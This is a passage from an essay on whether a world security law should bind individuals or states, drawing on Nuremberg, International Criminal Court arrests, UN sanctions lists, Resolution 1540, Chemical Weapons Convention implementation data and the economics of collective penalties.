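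Many people in the seceding states did side with the union. The western counties of Virginia broke away and formed their own state, and perhaps 100,000 white men from the Confederate states joined the Union army. Hamilton hardly had enslaved people in mind when he wrote of the body of the people, but they escaped in very large numbers, and many of the men enlisted. This support helped the union win the war but did not prevent it. Afterwards the government charged Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, with treason and held him for two years, but never tried him, partly because prosecutors feared that a Virginia jury would acquit him.

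Hamilton's exception for "mortal feuds" covers this war, but the world most needs a security law against a government that much of its nation supports.

The third confrontation went better for the union. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, although a federal court had approved their admission. On 20 September a federal judge ordered Faubus and two Guard commanders, by name, to stop. Faubus withdrew the soldiers, so up to this point a court order against three men had been enough.

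Three days later a mob surrounded the school, and the police took the students away for their safety. The mayor asked Washington for troops. President Eisenhower sent about a thousand paratroopers. He also put the Arkansas National Guard, which had kept the students out, under federal command, and its soldiers now had orders to protect them.

Here the officials split from their governor, as Hamilton had expected, but most white citizens did not. Nobody fought the paratroopers, but Faubus closed the city's high schools for the following school year, voters there supported the closure in a referendum, and the state re-elected him.

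The president's legal power over the Guard explains only part of this. Buchanan also had legal authority over the marshal in Charleston, and the marshal resigned. By 1957 the guardsmen had grown up in a country that had settled the question of secession, and Arkansas faced the federal army alone, whereas in 1861 six other states joined South Carolina within weeks. A world authority's constitution could give it the power to take over national troops, but that would leave Niebuhr's question of whether the troops would obey. Without that power, the authority would need something like Clark and Sohn's Peace Force, and the country it sent the force to would have to be disarmed.

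### Nuremberg and the suspects of 1920

The most famous trials of men whose governments had protected them took place after those governments had fallen. At Nuremberg, lawyers for the German leaders argued that international law governs the acts of sovereign states and provides no punishment for individuals, and that a state's sovereignty protects those who carry out acts of state. This was a serious argument under Oppenheim's classic doctrine.

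The judges rejected this argument in their 1946 judgment. They wrote that crimes against international law are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law can be enforced only by punishing those men. They noted that courts had long punished individuals for violating the laws of war. Under the tribunal's charter, high office gave no protection, and obedience to orders could at most reduce a sentence. The judges concluded that individuals have international duties that come before obedience to their own state. In case A, such a rule would oblige the scientists to refuse.

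Hamilton's premise that courts can punish only persons does not explain how to catch them. The Nuremberg tribunal did not face that problem because Germany had surrendered unconditionally and the Allies were governing it. The judges cited the surrender as a basis for the Allies' right to make the law the tribunal applied. They convicted 19 of the 22 defendants and sentenced 12 to death.

After the First World War, the Allies demanded German suspects from a German government that was still in office. In the Treaty of Versailles they announced that they would try the former Kaiser, Wilhelm II, but he had fled to the Netherlands, and the Dutch refused to give him up. In 1920 the Allies sent Germany a list of nearly 900 other suspects. The German government refused to surrender them and offered to try some itself. Its court at Leipzig tried a dozen men from a much shorter Allied list and convicted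 six, and the longest sentence was four years.

The law was less developed in 1920 than in 1946, which may account for some of the difference. But the Allies of 1920 wanted these men and had a treaty right to demand them. They were unwilling to start fighting again to get them. Faced with Hamilton's choice between war and letting the matter drop, they let most of it drop, even though the law they were enforcing applied to individuals.

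The tribunal that the Security Council set up in 1993 for crimes in the former Yugoslavia is the best example of a court reaching people whose government had protected them. It charged 161 people with war crimes and related offences, and by 2011 none of them was still a fugitive. Serbia had protected several of them. Its former president, Slobodan Milošević, lost power in October 2000, and the new government sent him to The Hague the following June, a day before a conference at which it hoped to raise more than a billion dollars in aid. Serbian police arrested General Ratko Mladić in May 2011, when his arrest was a European Union condition for Serbia's progress towards membership.

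So outsiders can sometimes use the pressure described in the previous section to make a government hand over a person. This may be easier than changing a policy, since a new government loses little by giving up its predecessor's general. But Mladić was arrested almost 16 years after his indictment, and the process was not entirely peaceful. NATO troops in Bosnia had arrested other suspects, and NATO had bombed Serbia in 1999.

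### How the International Criminal Court gets its prisoners

The International Criminal Court, which opened in The Hague in 2002, is the closest existing equivalent to the world federalists' court. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. It has around 125 member states but no police.

The International Criminal Court relies on states to arrest suspects. At the prosecutor's request, the judges issue a warrant if they find reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. The court then asks a state where the suspect is, or may go, to arrest him. Member states must do so through their own police and courts. Other states have no such duty unless the Security Council imposes one, as it did on Sudan in 2005 and Libya in 2011. The judges can confirm charges against a fugitive, but they cannot try him until he is in court.

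The International Criminal Court normally has to leave a case to a country that is genuinely investigating it, but under the Rome Statute it can take over if the country's proceedings are meant to shield the suspect. This gives the court authority over the case but not custody of the suspect, who is still in the hands of the government that held the sham trial. If a member state refuses to arrest someone, the judges can report it to the other members, or to the Security Council if the Council referred the case, but they cannot fine the state.

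By the end of 2025, judges at the International Criminal Court had made about sixty arrest warrants public. States had taken a little over twenty suspects into custody, roughly thirty were still at large, and most of the others had died. No government has handed over its own serving leader. Those detained have mainly been rebels their governments wanted to be rid of and former leaders whose rivals had taken power.

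Leaders wanted by the International Criminal Court can visit some of its member states without being arrested. Sudan's president, Omar al-Bashir, attended a summit in South Africa in 2015 and flew home. Vladimir Putin visited Mongolia in 2024 and Tajikistan in 2025. Hungary received Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in April 2025. In January 2025 Italian police arrested a Libyan prison chief wanted for murder and torture, but Italy released him within days and flew him home on a government plane. The court's judges later found that Italy had failed in its duty to cooperate.

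Rodrigo Duterte's arrest shows that domestic politics have to change before a court can reach someone his government protects. As president of the Philippines, he withdrew the country from the International Criminal Court in 2019, while its prosecutor was looking into thousands of killings in his campaign against drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member, but his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., said for years that he would not help the investigators. Then the alliance between the two families collapsed, and on 11 March 2025 Philippine police arrested Duterte at Manila's airport and put him on a plane to The Hague that night. In January 2026 the judges found him fit to take part in the hearing on the charges, scheduled for February.

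This was the kind of arrest Hamilton hoped for, carried out by local officers without a war. But the officers were obeying their own president, and the arrest came only after the government stopped protecting Duterte. A court can wait that long to try a past crime, but waiting is dangerous when a secret stockpile is growing every month.

A powerful state can also impose penalties on the court's officials as individuals. After the judges issued a warrant for Netanyahu in November 2024, President Trump authorised sanctions on people who worked on cases against Americans or their allies. By the end of 2025 the United States had sanctioned eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors. It can freeze their American assets and keep them out of the country, and banks and technology companies elsewhere often drop such people as customers. The United States can therefore make their private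 lives difficult without confronting them in person.

Other governments have tried to leave the court. Hungary gave formal notice in June 2025, to take effect a year later. In September Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, all under military rule, announced that they were leaving at once, although the statute requires a year's notice. The court has survived, but such departures would damage a security law more, because the governments most likely to leave are those with something to hide.

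### Aggression as a crime of leaders

Aggression is the closest of the International Criminal Court's four crimes to what a world security law would forbid. In a 2010 amendment, the court's members limited the crime to the very few people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action. The court has had jurisdiction over the crime since July 2018 and has not charged anyone with it.

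Limiting liability to leaders makes sense for a war. A conscript can seldom judge whether his country's invasion is lawful, and if fighting alone made him a criminal, he would have little reason to obey the laws of war. After the main Nuremberg trial, an American tribunal acquitted German field commanders of waging aggressive war because they had carried out the policy but had not shaped it.

A plutonium law with the same limit would lose one of the main advantages of binding individuals. In case A, the minister would be guilty but his scientists would not, so the law would give them no reason to refuse. Drafters don't have to copy the limit, because a technician who hides plutonium from inspectors knows what he is doing much better than a conscript knows the law of war.

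The International Criminal Court cannot charge nationals of non-member states with aggression unless the Security Council refers the case. This protects Russia's leaders, because Russia is not a member of the court and can veto a referral. In July 2025 the court's member states failed to agree on removing the exemption and put the matter off until 2029.

The month before, Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation, had tried to get around it by signing an agreement to create a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. The tribunal may try defendants in their absence, but it must suspend any case against a serving president, prime minister or foreign minister until he leaves office. European governments were still setting it up in 2026. Its designers have kept Hamilton's principle that a person should answer for the war, but have accepted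 that for now they cannot reach the person most responsible.

Some governments have seized a foreign ruler by force. In December 1989 the United States invaded Panama with more than 20,000 soldiers, partly to arrest its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on drug charges. He surrendered after two weeks, by which time several hundred Panamanians had died. In January 2026 American forces raided Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug charges. The raid was over in hours, but dozens of people died.

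Both arrests support the objection, because each time the Americans had to overpower the state's defenders to reach the man they wanted. They also show that the fighting can be much shorter than Hamilton's word "war" suggests if the attacker is far stronger and wants only one person. Neither operation enforced a shared law, and many governments called both illegal. Nobody is likely to try such a raid on the president of a country with nuclear weapons.

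Killing someone in a defiant country is easier than arresting him. In 2007 the Security Council sanctioned the Iranian physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh for his work on weapons. In 2020 he was killed on a road near Tehran in an attack that Iran and most observers linked to Israel, and in June 2025 Israel killed more than a dozen other nuclear scientists. Such killings use armed force against individuals and spare most of the population, as the federalists wanted, but the targets get no trial.

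### Putting a name on a list

The Security Council can also act on individuals without sending anyone into their country. A committee of all 15 Council members puts a person's name on a list, and every state must then freeze his money and, in most cases, refuse him entry. The committee normally decides by consensus and holds no trial.

When a government protects someone under sanctions, banks and border guards in other countries have to enforce them. In December 2006 the UN Security Council listed a dozen Iranians involved in nuclear and missile work. The sanctions could stop them from using foreign accounts, but an official who is paid at home and seldom travels may hardly notice. Listing probably works better against a private maker in case B, who has to buy parts abroad and wants to spend his profits there.

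The lack of a trial became a problem in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 the Council's committee listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda, and the European Union froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence. He sued in the Union's courts, which first held that they could review a measure based on a Security Council decision only against the most basic norms of international law. In 2008 the Court of Justice disagreed. It left the Council's list in place but annulled the European regulation as it applied to Kadi, because the Union had given him no chance to answer the accusations.

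The Union sent him a short summary of reasons and listed him again. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court ruled in his favour because the Union had produced no evidence for the accusations he denied. The committee had removed him from its own list the year before.

The Security Council created an ombudsperson in 2009 to review requests for removal from the al-Qaeda list. A recommendation to remove a name now takes effect unless every committee member rejects it or one member refers the question to the Council. People on most of the Council's other lists have no such reviewer.

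Hamilton expected judges to side with the union's law against a state that obstructed it. In *Kadi*, European judges blocked a common sanctions measure to protect a person from the common authority, and no government was shielding him. A world security law that acts on individuals will face similar review by judges, and probably should. Each safeguard they add will slow the use of sanctions lists, which are attractive partly because they are fast.

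### Whether warrants deter, isolate and spare

A federalist can accept much of this record and still defend individual liability. Even if the police can't reach a leader today, the law may deter others, separate him from his supporters and spare his people from punishment. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

There is some evidence that the International Criminal Court deters killings. In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), the political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons compared countries over time and found that governments tended to kill fewer civilians after joining the court and as its activity increased. The effect on rebel groups was weaker and appeared mainly among those that wanted recognition. States that join may differ from those that don't in ways that such a study can't fully control for. The study also measured only killings, so whether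 a distant court would deter a scientist at a secret plutonium plant is still a guess.

Warrants from the International Criminal Court isolate leaders abroad. Putin stayed away from a summit in Johannesburg in 2023 because South Africa would have had a duty to arrest him. At home, warrants and charges often build support for leaders instead. The Kenyan politicians Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto were on opposing sides in the violence after the 2007 election. After the prosecutor charged both of them, they formed an alliance, campaigned against the court and won the presidency in 2013. The cases against them later collapsed, and the prosecutor complained of missing evidence and pressure on witnesses. Netanyahu's main rivals condemned the warrant against him. Voters in Davao elected Duterte mayor while he was detained in The Hague.

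Streit had argued that arresting only the guilty gives nobody else a reason to resist. These voters and politicians were not on trial, but they found a reason anyway, because they saw the charge as an attack on their group. This is what Claude would have expected. (Milošević did lose power 16 months after his indictment, but Serbians had also lived through a lost war and years of sanctions.)

Penalising a leader personally does not in itself punish the population. A frozen bank account does much less harm than the trade embargo on Iraq in the 1990s, which impoverished millions of people and left Saddam Hussein in office. But a leader can respond in ways that hurt the population. When the International Criminal Court issued its first warrant for al-Bashir in March 2009, Sudan expelled 13 foreign aid organisations that had been feeding and treating people in Darfur. Governments also rarely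 use personal penalties alone. Russia's president faces an arrest warrant, and Russians also live under broad economic sanctions.

Pakistan protected Abdul Qadeer Khan, though no world court had a warrant for him. Khan, who had led the country's enrichment work, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In February 2004 he confessed on television, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. A law binding individuals would have put Khan himself in breach, and a warrant would have forced Musharraf to refuse in public, which Hamilton thought governments would find dangerous. But Musharraf was already refusing in public, and four months after the pardon the United States, which needed his help in Afghanistan, named Pakistan a major ally outside NATO.

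## Making each government police its own people

In April 2004, less than three months after Musharraf pardoned Khan, the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. Khan's business had exposed a gap in the law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade governments to spread nuclear weapons, but many governments had never passed matching rules for their own companies. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Khan's customer in Libya when Malaysia had no general law controlling such exports.

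United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540 orders every state to adopt and enforce laws against private persons who make, hold, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard the materials and control their export. The chair of the 1540 Committee (2025), which tracks how states carry out the resolution, noted that the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers threats to peace. The order therefore binds every UN member, including Pakistan, India and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

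Such an order requires each state to pass its own law binding individuals, and the country's own police arrest those who break it. No government has to admit foreign police, which is probably why governments have accepted this way of applying law to individuals but never the federalists' version.

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention imposes the same kind of duty, so a chemist can go to prison for breaking a treaty addressed to states. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, quoted in a CBW Events report on a 2025 meeting, is vaguer. It requires each member to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the making of biological weapons, and the member decides what is necessary.

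In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed to disarm the whole world this way. According to Partan, in the second of the American outline's three stages, countries that had not yet done so would pass laws "imposing legal obligations on individuals and organizations under their jurisdiction", with penalties for disobedience. The Soviet draft was more specific in places. It would have made any attempt to rebuild nuclear weapons a crime and required laws against all military training. It would also have left each state only a limited police force with light firearms, according to the text reprinted in the United Nations' *Existing Principles and Proposals for the Conduct of Disarmament Negotiations* (1977). The police who enforced the ban would then have been the only armed body in the country, and they would have answered to the government.

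Partan recognized that national enforcement might control only what the government already opposed. His partial answer was that a government has several branches, and that stopping it from acting is easier than making it act. If every country had to pass its disarmament laws before the last weapons were gone, a legislature that changed its mind would have to repeal them, and a president or a court might block the repeal. He thought this would work only where the courts were reasonably independent.

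Hamilton's contrast between doing nothing and resisting openly also applies to a government's duty to legislate. A government can evade this duty very easily before it has passed the law, and less easily afterwards. Drafters could therefore require each country to pass the national law before it receives any benefit from joining.

### Sixty-three missing laws

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require that, and its record is the best test of the method. The OPCW tracks a basic set of measures that every member needs, including a ban on the acts the convention forbids, criminal penalties and jurisdiction over nationals abroad. OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports the status of these measures in 2013 and July 2025, and OPCW (2019) covers the period between.

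| | Laws cover all basic measures | Laws cover some | No law reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 107 | 35 | 47 |
| 2019 | 119 | 41 | 33 |
| 2025 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the treaty took effect, 63 of its 193 members had not passed all the laws it requires. The number with complete laws has grown by about two a year since 2013, and at that pace the last country would finish in the late 2050s. More members have the required criminal laws, with 150 reporting complete penalties for breaking the treaty's main ban.

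On 20 March 1995, before the convention had taken effect anywhere, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. Police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound months earlier, but no Japanese law forbade making the gas. Parliament passed one in April. This was case C, and the government would gladly have stopped the makers. The anti-terrorism policy that OPCW (2026) describes rests on the idea that carrying out the whole convention "is in itself a contribution" to fighting terrorism, and the Aum attack is good evidence for that idea.

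From outside, the gaps look like the quiet omissions that Hamilton predicted. No government has announced that it rejects the duty, but of the 27 members with no law, only nine answered the OPCW's 2025 request for news. Twenty-five had at some point reported a draft, but some members' drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have dropped theirs and are starting again. Hamilton also warned that a common authority can seldom tell the unwilling from the unable, and the OPCW has this trouble because its figures come from the governments themselves. The explanations it lists are that other business seemed more urgent, elections replaced the people who understood the issue, ministries did not coordinate, or nobody knew how to draft the bill.

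These are mostly believable. The members with incomplete laws include Iceland, Andorra and San Marino, which are not suspected of seeking nerve gas. Those with no law at all include Libya and Syria, which both once had chemical arsenals, but also Kenya, Jamaica and Tuvalu. Hamilton expected pride and self-interest to cause disobedience, but neglect seems to explain most of these gaps.

His prediction that disobedience would spread has also failed so far, since the number of complete laws keeps rising. This may be because a country takes on no extra burden when its neighbour has no statute, whereas an American state that paid its requisition was supporting the states that did not.

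His point about needing thirteen legislatures to agree has held up much better. In 2019 the treaty's members added new chemicals to the list of the most tightly controlled ones, including the Novichok nerve agents that had poisoned people in England the year before. The change bound every member from June 2020. Five years later, 82 of the 193 members had it in their national law, including those where this happened automatically. Another 99 had either not made the change or not told the OPCW. By contrast, Clark and Sohn's conference could have defined a new offence for everyone in one vote.

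Resolution 1540 is harder to score because it covers far more subjects. A United Nations statement of November 2025 reports that 156 states have named an official as a point of contact, but naming one does not show that a state has passed the laws the resolution requires. According to a United Nations press release, delegates at a Security Council meeting that August said that some states lacked the expertise to carry out the resolution. The 1540 Committee matches states that ask for assistance with states that offer it. It has also published its first voluntary guide to export controls, according to *1540 in Focus* (2026), a newsletter of the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), but the Committee cannot punish anyone for ignoring the guide.

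Governments are still passing such laws, though slowly. Malaysia passed its export law in 2010, six years after the resolution. Viet Nam adopted a law of 36 articles on weapons of mass destruction and their financing on 23 August 2026, with 473 of 474 deputies in favour, according to Việt Nam News' *National Assembly passes law on preventing proliferation of weapons of mass destruction*. The law takes effect in July 2027.

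### Arrest on a foreign holiday

Even if all 193 countries passed perfect statutes, some people who make chemical weapons could still escape prosecution. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each country's law to cover its own territory and its own nationals. If a chemist makes nerve gas at home on his government's orders, his own country's prosecutors will not charge him, and if he goes abroad, the country he visits will often have no jurisdiction over what he did.

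The Harvard Sussex Program, a research group on chemical and biological weapons led by the biologist Matthew Meselson at Harvard and Julian Perry Robinson at Sussex, drafted a convention to deal with this. It would make it a crime under international law for anyone knowingly to develop, produce, keep, transfer or use these weapons, or to order or help someone else to do so. A member state that found a suspect on its territory would have to extradite him or put him on trial, whatever his nationality and wherever he had acted. Holding office or following orders would not be a defence.

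Under the draft, any member could enforce the law against any other member's officials, so it needs no world court or world police. A government could protect its officials only within its own borders. Treaties against hijacking and torture already work like this. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, at a London clinic at the request of a Spanish judge. Chile had protected him for years, but Britain's highest court held that the torture treaty had removed his immunity. Britain sent him home in March 2000 because it judged him too ill for trial.

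A minister still in office is safer from prosecution abroad, because the International Court of Justice ruled in 2002 that a serving foreign minister is immune from the criminal courts of other countries. A treaty would have to remove that immunity explicitly. The minister's scientists would be much more exposed, and a young chemist might well object to a job that ruled out travel to conferences abroad. This deterrent is modest, and it wouldn't work on someone who had no wish to travel.

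Governments have never opened negotiations on the Harvard Sussex draft. In 2005 they did agree on a treaty against nuclear terrorism, which requires members to try or extradite anyone who holds radioactive material with intent to cause death or serious damage. It covers case C and parts of case B, but because it exempts the activities of states' own armed forces, it doesn't cover a minister who has his army build up the stock. The governments that wrote it were evidently willing to let foreign courts try private makers but not their own soldiers.

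### Letting people sue

A duty to legislate depends on 193 parliaments to carry it out. European law can bypass its members' parliaments through direct effect, which means that national courts apply the common rule even if their country has passed no statute to implement it.

The rule comes from a dispute over import duty on a chemical used in glue. In 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported some of the chemical from Germany, and Dutch customs charged 8 percent. The rate had been 3 percent when the treaty founding the European Economic Community took effect, and the treaty forbade members to raise duties on one another's goods. The firm complained to a Dutch tax tribunal, which asked the Community's Court of Justice whether a company could rely on the treaty.

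Three of the six member governments argued that the firm could not rely on the treaty in a national court. They said the treaty created obligations between states, and if the Netherlands had broken it, the Commission or another member could take the Netherlands to court. In February 1963 the judges ruled for the firm. They held that the Community was a new kind of legal order whose subjects included both the member states and their nationals. A national court could apply the rule on customs duties because it was clear and unconditional, required governments only to refrain from acting, and needed no further legislation.

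The Danzig judges of 1928 had said that a treaty can give rights to individuals if its parties intend it to. In *Van Gend en Loos*, half the parties denied in court that they had intended this, but the judges inferred the intention from the treaty's purpose. Critics have called this an invention. The governments accepted the ruling, perhaps because it first required only a small payment, a refund on a shipment of glue chemicals.

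The judges also argued, on practical grounds, that "the vigilance of individuals concerned to protect their rights" would add to the supervision by the Commission and other members. The Commission has limited staff and may have political reasons to leave a member alone, while an importer who has paid too much has a strong reason to read the treaty and hire a lawyer.

National officials carry out the ruling, so the European Community needs no police force of its own. A Dutch tribunal decides the case, and the Dutch treasury pays the refund. A government that wants to keep breaking Community law must disobey its own judges, which governments usually avoid. Hamilton had hoped that state judges would uphold the union's law against their own legislature. National judges in the Community mostly did so, without a federal army to back them.

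The Court later extended this to a member's failure to pass a law. Italy had not carried out a European rule that protected workers' wages when their employer went bankrupt, and a 1989 ruling against it had little effect. In 1991, in the *Francovich* case, the Court held that workers who had lost money because of the missing law could claim compensation from the Italian state. Italians could now use their own courts to make the state pay for what Hamilton had seen as the easiest form of disobedience, failing to pass a law.

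A security law could make some use of direct effect. For example, a licensed reactor company that pays for inspections could sue its government for exempting a rival. But most of the conditions that direct effect depends on are missing when someone hides plutonium. The importer knew he had paid 8 percent, whereas the neighbours of a secret stock don't know it exists and have lost nothing yet, so nobody has both the knowledge and the motive to sue. Direct effect also achieves little in countries without independent judges, which are among those a weapons authority would worry about most.

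Direct effect is also limited because it mainly gives people claims against their government, while a weapons ban has to impose duties on people. In one Dutch case, prosecutors charged a café with selling fizzy tap water as mineral water, relying on a European directive that the Netherlands had not yet put into national law. The Court of Justice refused to allow this in 1987, because a directive cannot create criminal liability without a national law. A treaty could define crimes precisely enough for national courts to apply without a statute, but governments would have to choose that openly when they signed, rather than leave judges to discover it later.

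### Punishing the state for its people

The remaining question is what should happen to a government that fails in its duty. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist, defined the relevant terms in *General Theory of Law and State* (1945). In his usage, a person is obliged if his own conduct can bring on a penalty, and responsible if the penalty falls on him. Usually the same person is both. When the law instead punishes a group for what one member did, Kelsen called it collective responsibility.

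He thought it typical of primitive law, such as the feud in which a murdered man's relatives may kill any member of the killer's family. He put war and reprisals between states in the same class, because they fall on whole populations. Medieval trade had a milder form, in which a merchant cheated by a foreigner could ask his own ruler for a licence to seize cargo from any of the foreigner's countrymen.

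Kelsen's account also precisely describes a duty to legislate. The treaty specifies what must not happen and leaves national law to determine who must refrain and who goes to prison. But if the state fails in this duty, the international penalty falls on the state, and therefore on its people. Kelsen wanted to move away from this, and in *Peace Through Law* (1944) he proposed a treaty under which an international court could punish the individuals who had taken a country to war.

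In his 2003 article "Collective Sanctions", Daryl Levinson defended part of what Kelsen called primitive. An authority may punish a group even if it doesn't think the members deserve it, because they know the offender and can easily watch and stop him, while the authority can do none of this. The punishment delegates policing to the members, who are best placed to do it.

England's Norman kings used this method after 1066. When someone killed a Norman and the local people did not produce the killer, the whole district paid a fine. The Normans were few, and villagers who hated them were hiding the killers. The villagers already knew who had done it, while officials could have searched for weeks. The fine was a practical way to stop villagers from hiding killers, although it took money from people who had killed nobody.

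Making a group police its own members works only if the group can control them and fears a collective penalty more than it likes the offender. Otherwise the penalty can unite the group against whoever imposes it, as Streit thought had happened in Italy.

Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, two American law professors, applied similar economic reasoning to states in a 2007 article on state and individual responsibility, comparing a state to an employer. If a delivery driver runs someone over, the victim can usually claim from the company, because the driver has little money and the company can choose careful drivers and check the brakes. A state likewise hires, trains and disciplines its soldiers, so it makes sense to hold the state liable for their acts. It has much less control over private citizens, which helps explain why it is normally responsible under international law for their acts only when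 it failed to take proper care. Individual liability becomes more useful where penalties on the state are too weak or would do too much harm to others.

### A penalty of $625 million

Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance each year that some private group will build up an illegal stock of plutonium. For $50 million a year, its government could guard its reactors and investigate suspicious orders, which would cut the chance to 2 percent. World law fines the state an amount *P* whenever a stock turns up. The government can expect to pay, each year:

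- without policing: 10% × *P*
- with policing: $50 million + 2% × *P*

Policing is cheaper than doing nothing when 8 percent of the fine, *P*, is more than $50 million, so the fine has to exceed $625 million. With a $1 billion fine, for example, the government expects to lose $100 million a year if it does nothing and $70 million if it polices. Hungary's fines from the European Union have totaled more than $625 million, so the figure is plausible.

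The scheme is appealing because the world authority does not need to know how to police the country, or even who lives there. It sets a penalty, and the government finds the cheapest way to avoid it. This suits case C, where the government already opposes the maker and needs only a reason to spend the money.

The size of the fine needed depends on how many stocks are discovered and which governments the law punishes. If half of all stocks never come to light, the fine must double to $1.25 billion. If the law fines only governments that failed to take care, anything above $500 million is enough, because a government that polices its people runs no risk of a fine. This rule is also fairer to a government that did its best. But a tribunal then has to decide whether the government took care, and a government that made only a token effort will present it as evidence that it did.

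Good policing also uncovers violations, which can remove a government's incentive to police. Suppose outsiders notice only one in five of the stocks in a country that does not look for them, while police who do look find every stock that remains. The chance of a fine is then 2 percent without policing (a fifth of 10 percent) and 2 percent with it. The government would spend $50 million a year on policing without reducing its chance of a fine, however large the fine. The American law professor Jennifer Arlen made this point about companies in 1994, in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. The usual remedy is to waive the fine for any violation the government itself reports. In this example, policing would then save the government money if the fine for a stock that others discover is above $2.5 billion.

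If drafters set an enormous fine to be safe, they could give governments a reason to adopt mass surveillance. Suppose a government could cut the risk of a violation from 2 percent to 1 percent by spending another $100 million on reading every physicist's mail. Any fine above $10 billion would make that worthwhile. The world authority would not have ordered this surveillance by national police, but its fine would have caused it.

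Some governments are unable to police their own people, and fining them would not change that. Somalia, for example, has not controlled all its territory for decades, and a fine would not help it guard its borders. In such cases it makes more sense for other governments to pay for the policing. If the harm from a stock is more than $625 million, they gain by spending the $50 million themselves, and an atomic explosion in a city would do far more harm than that. The United States did something like this from 1991, when Congress began to pay for securing Soviet nuclear weapons and materials in the countries that inherited them.

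In case B, ministers have a reason to want the maker to succeed. Suppose they would gain $100 million from his stock, through bribes, say, and feel only a tenth of whatever the treasury pays. Every dollar of private gain then needs ten dollars of public fine to offset it:

$625 million + ($100 million ÷ 0.1) = $1.625 billion

So the penalty has to be much larger, and most of it falls on taxpayers who had no share in the bribes. Individual liability does better here because a minister who risks arrest abroad or loses his foreign bank account bears the whole loss himself. Delegated policing can still work in case B, but it works best as a supplement to penalties on the people doing the shielding.

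The 10 percent was the risk that private persons would act against the government's wishes. In case A the government itself has decided to act, so there is nobody to delegate enforcement to. To deter the rulers, the fine would have to exceed what they think the plutonium is worth, and possibly no fine would be large enough.

Case A has arisen twice under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the national laws made no difference either time. Syria, which has still not reported passing such a law, used nerve gas and chlorine on its own people under Bashar al-Assad. In April 2021, the treaty's members suspended Syria's rights, including its vote, until it resolved 19 questions about its declared stockpile, according to The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the members' conferences. Assad never resolved them, and rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates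 Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria got its vote back in July 2026 because circumstances had changed.

Russia is on the OPCW's list of countries whose laws cover every basic measure. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain accused Russian operatives of the 2018 Novichok attack in England and Russian forces of using toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies such charges. If Britain is right, the police and prosecutors responsible for enforcing Russia's chemical weapons law work for the government that broke the Chemical Weapons Convention.

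## What has to be watched: nations, sites or persons

Outsiders can't rely on Russian prosecutors to tell them whether Russia is making nerve agents, so someone else has to inspect. Whether the law binds states or individuals doesn't determine where inspectors should look, although much of the fear of world law comes from assuming that it does.

Every country has laws that bind everyone, but its police watch very few people. Murder is illegal for everyone in the United States, but the police don't monitor all 340 million people to prevent it. They look for the killer after someone finds a body, and in some recent years they have made an arrest in only about half of cases. Most American adults must report their income, but the tax authority audits fewer than one personal return in two hundred.

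Conversely, a treaty that binds only states may require inspectors to watch people closely. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), written for the American government, considers a treaty under which nations would promise not to make atomic bombs and foreign inspectors would check. It cites an estimate that a single plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question individuals whatever their rank, and keep track of where scientists, technologists and probably even students were working. None of these people would be liable under the treaty, but inspectors would have to watch them because a government can break its promise only through people.

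How closely inspectors must watch people depends on how few people could commit the violation, whether punishing them afterwards is good enough, and whether there is a choke point, meaning a scarce material, machine or site that every violator needs.

### How many people could do it

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one person in a million would build a weapon of mass destruction if he could, and that the police catch 99 percent of those who try. The number who succeed then depends almost entirely on how many people have the means.

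| People with the means | Expected would-be violators | Expected number the police miss |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 80 |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If everyone has the means, even excellent police would miss 80 of the 8,000 would-be violators, and they would have to catch about 99.99 percent to miss fewer than one. They would also have to watch everybody, since they can't know in advance who the 8,000 are. If only 10,000 people have the means, there is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of them is a would-be violator, and watching the other 8 billion would achieve almost nothing.

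The last row is too optimistic, because it assumes that people with the means are no more likely than anyone else to have the will. Aum Shinrikyo recruited trained chemists, and Khan was willing to sell what he knew. If one in a thousand of the 10,000 people would sell, there would be ten sellers. But 10,000 is still few enough for employers to run background checks on everyone.

Larger groups are also easier to detect, because any member may reveal the plan. If each member has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, a group of five has a 95 percent chance of keeping the secret for that year, a group of 100 has a 37 percent chance, and a group of 1,000 has almost none. A violation that one person can commit alone is therefore the hardest to detect without watching individuals.

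Governments are few, but they are much more likely than a random person to want a nuclear bomb. Nine have one now, and several others have tried to build one. So inspectors should assume that some government will break the law. That is a good reason to inspect every country's nuclear plants, but not to watch its whole population.

### Whether punishment can wait

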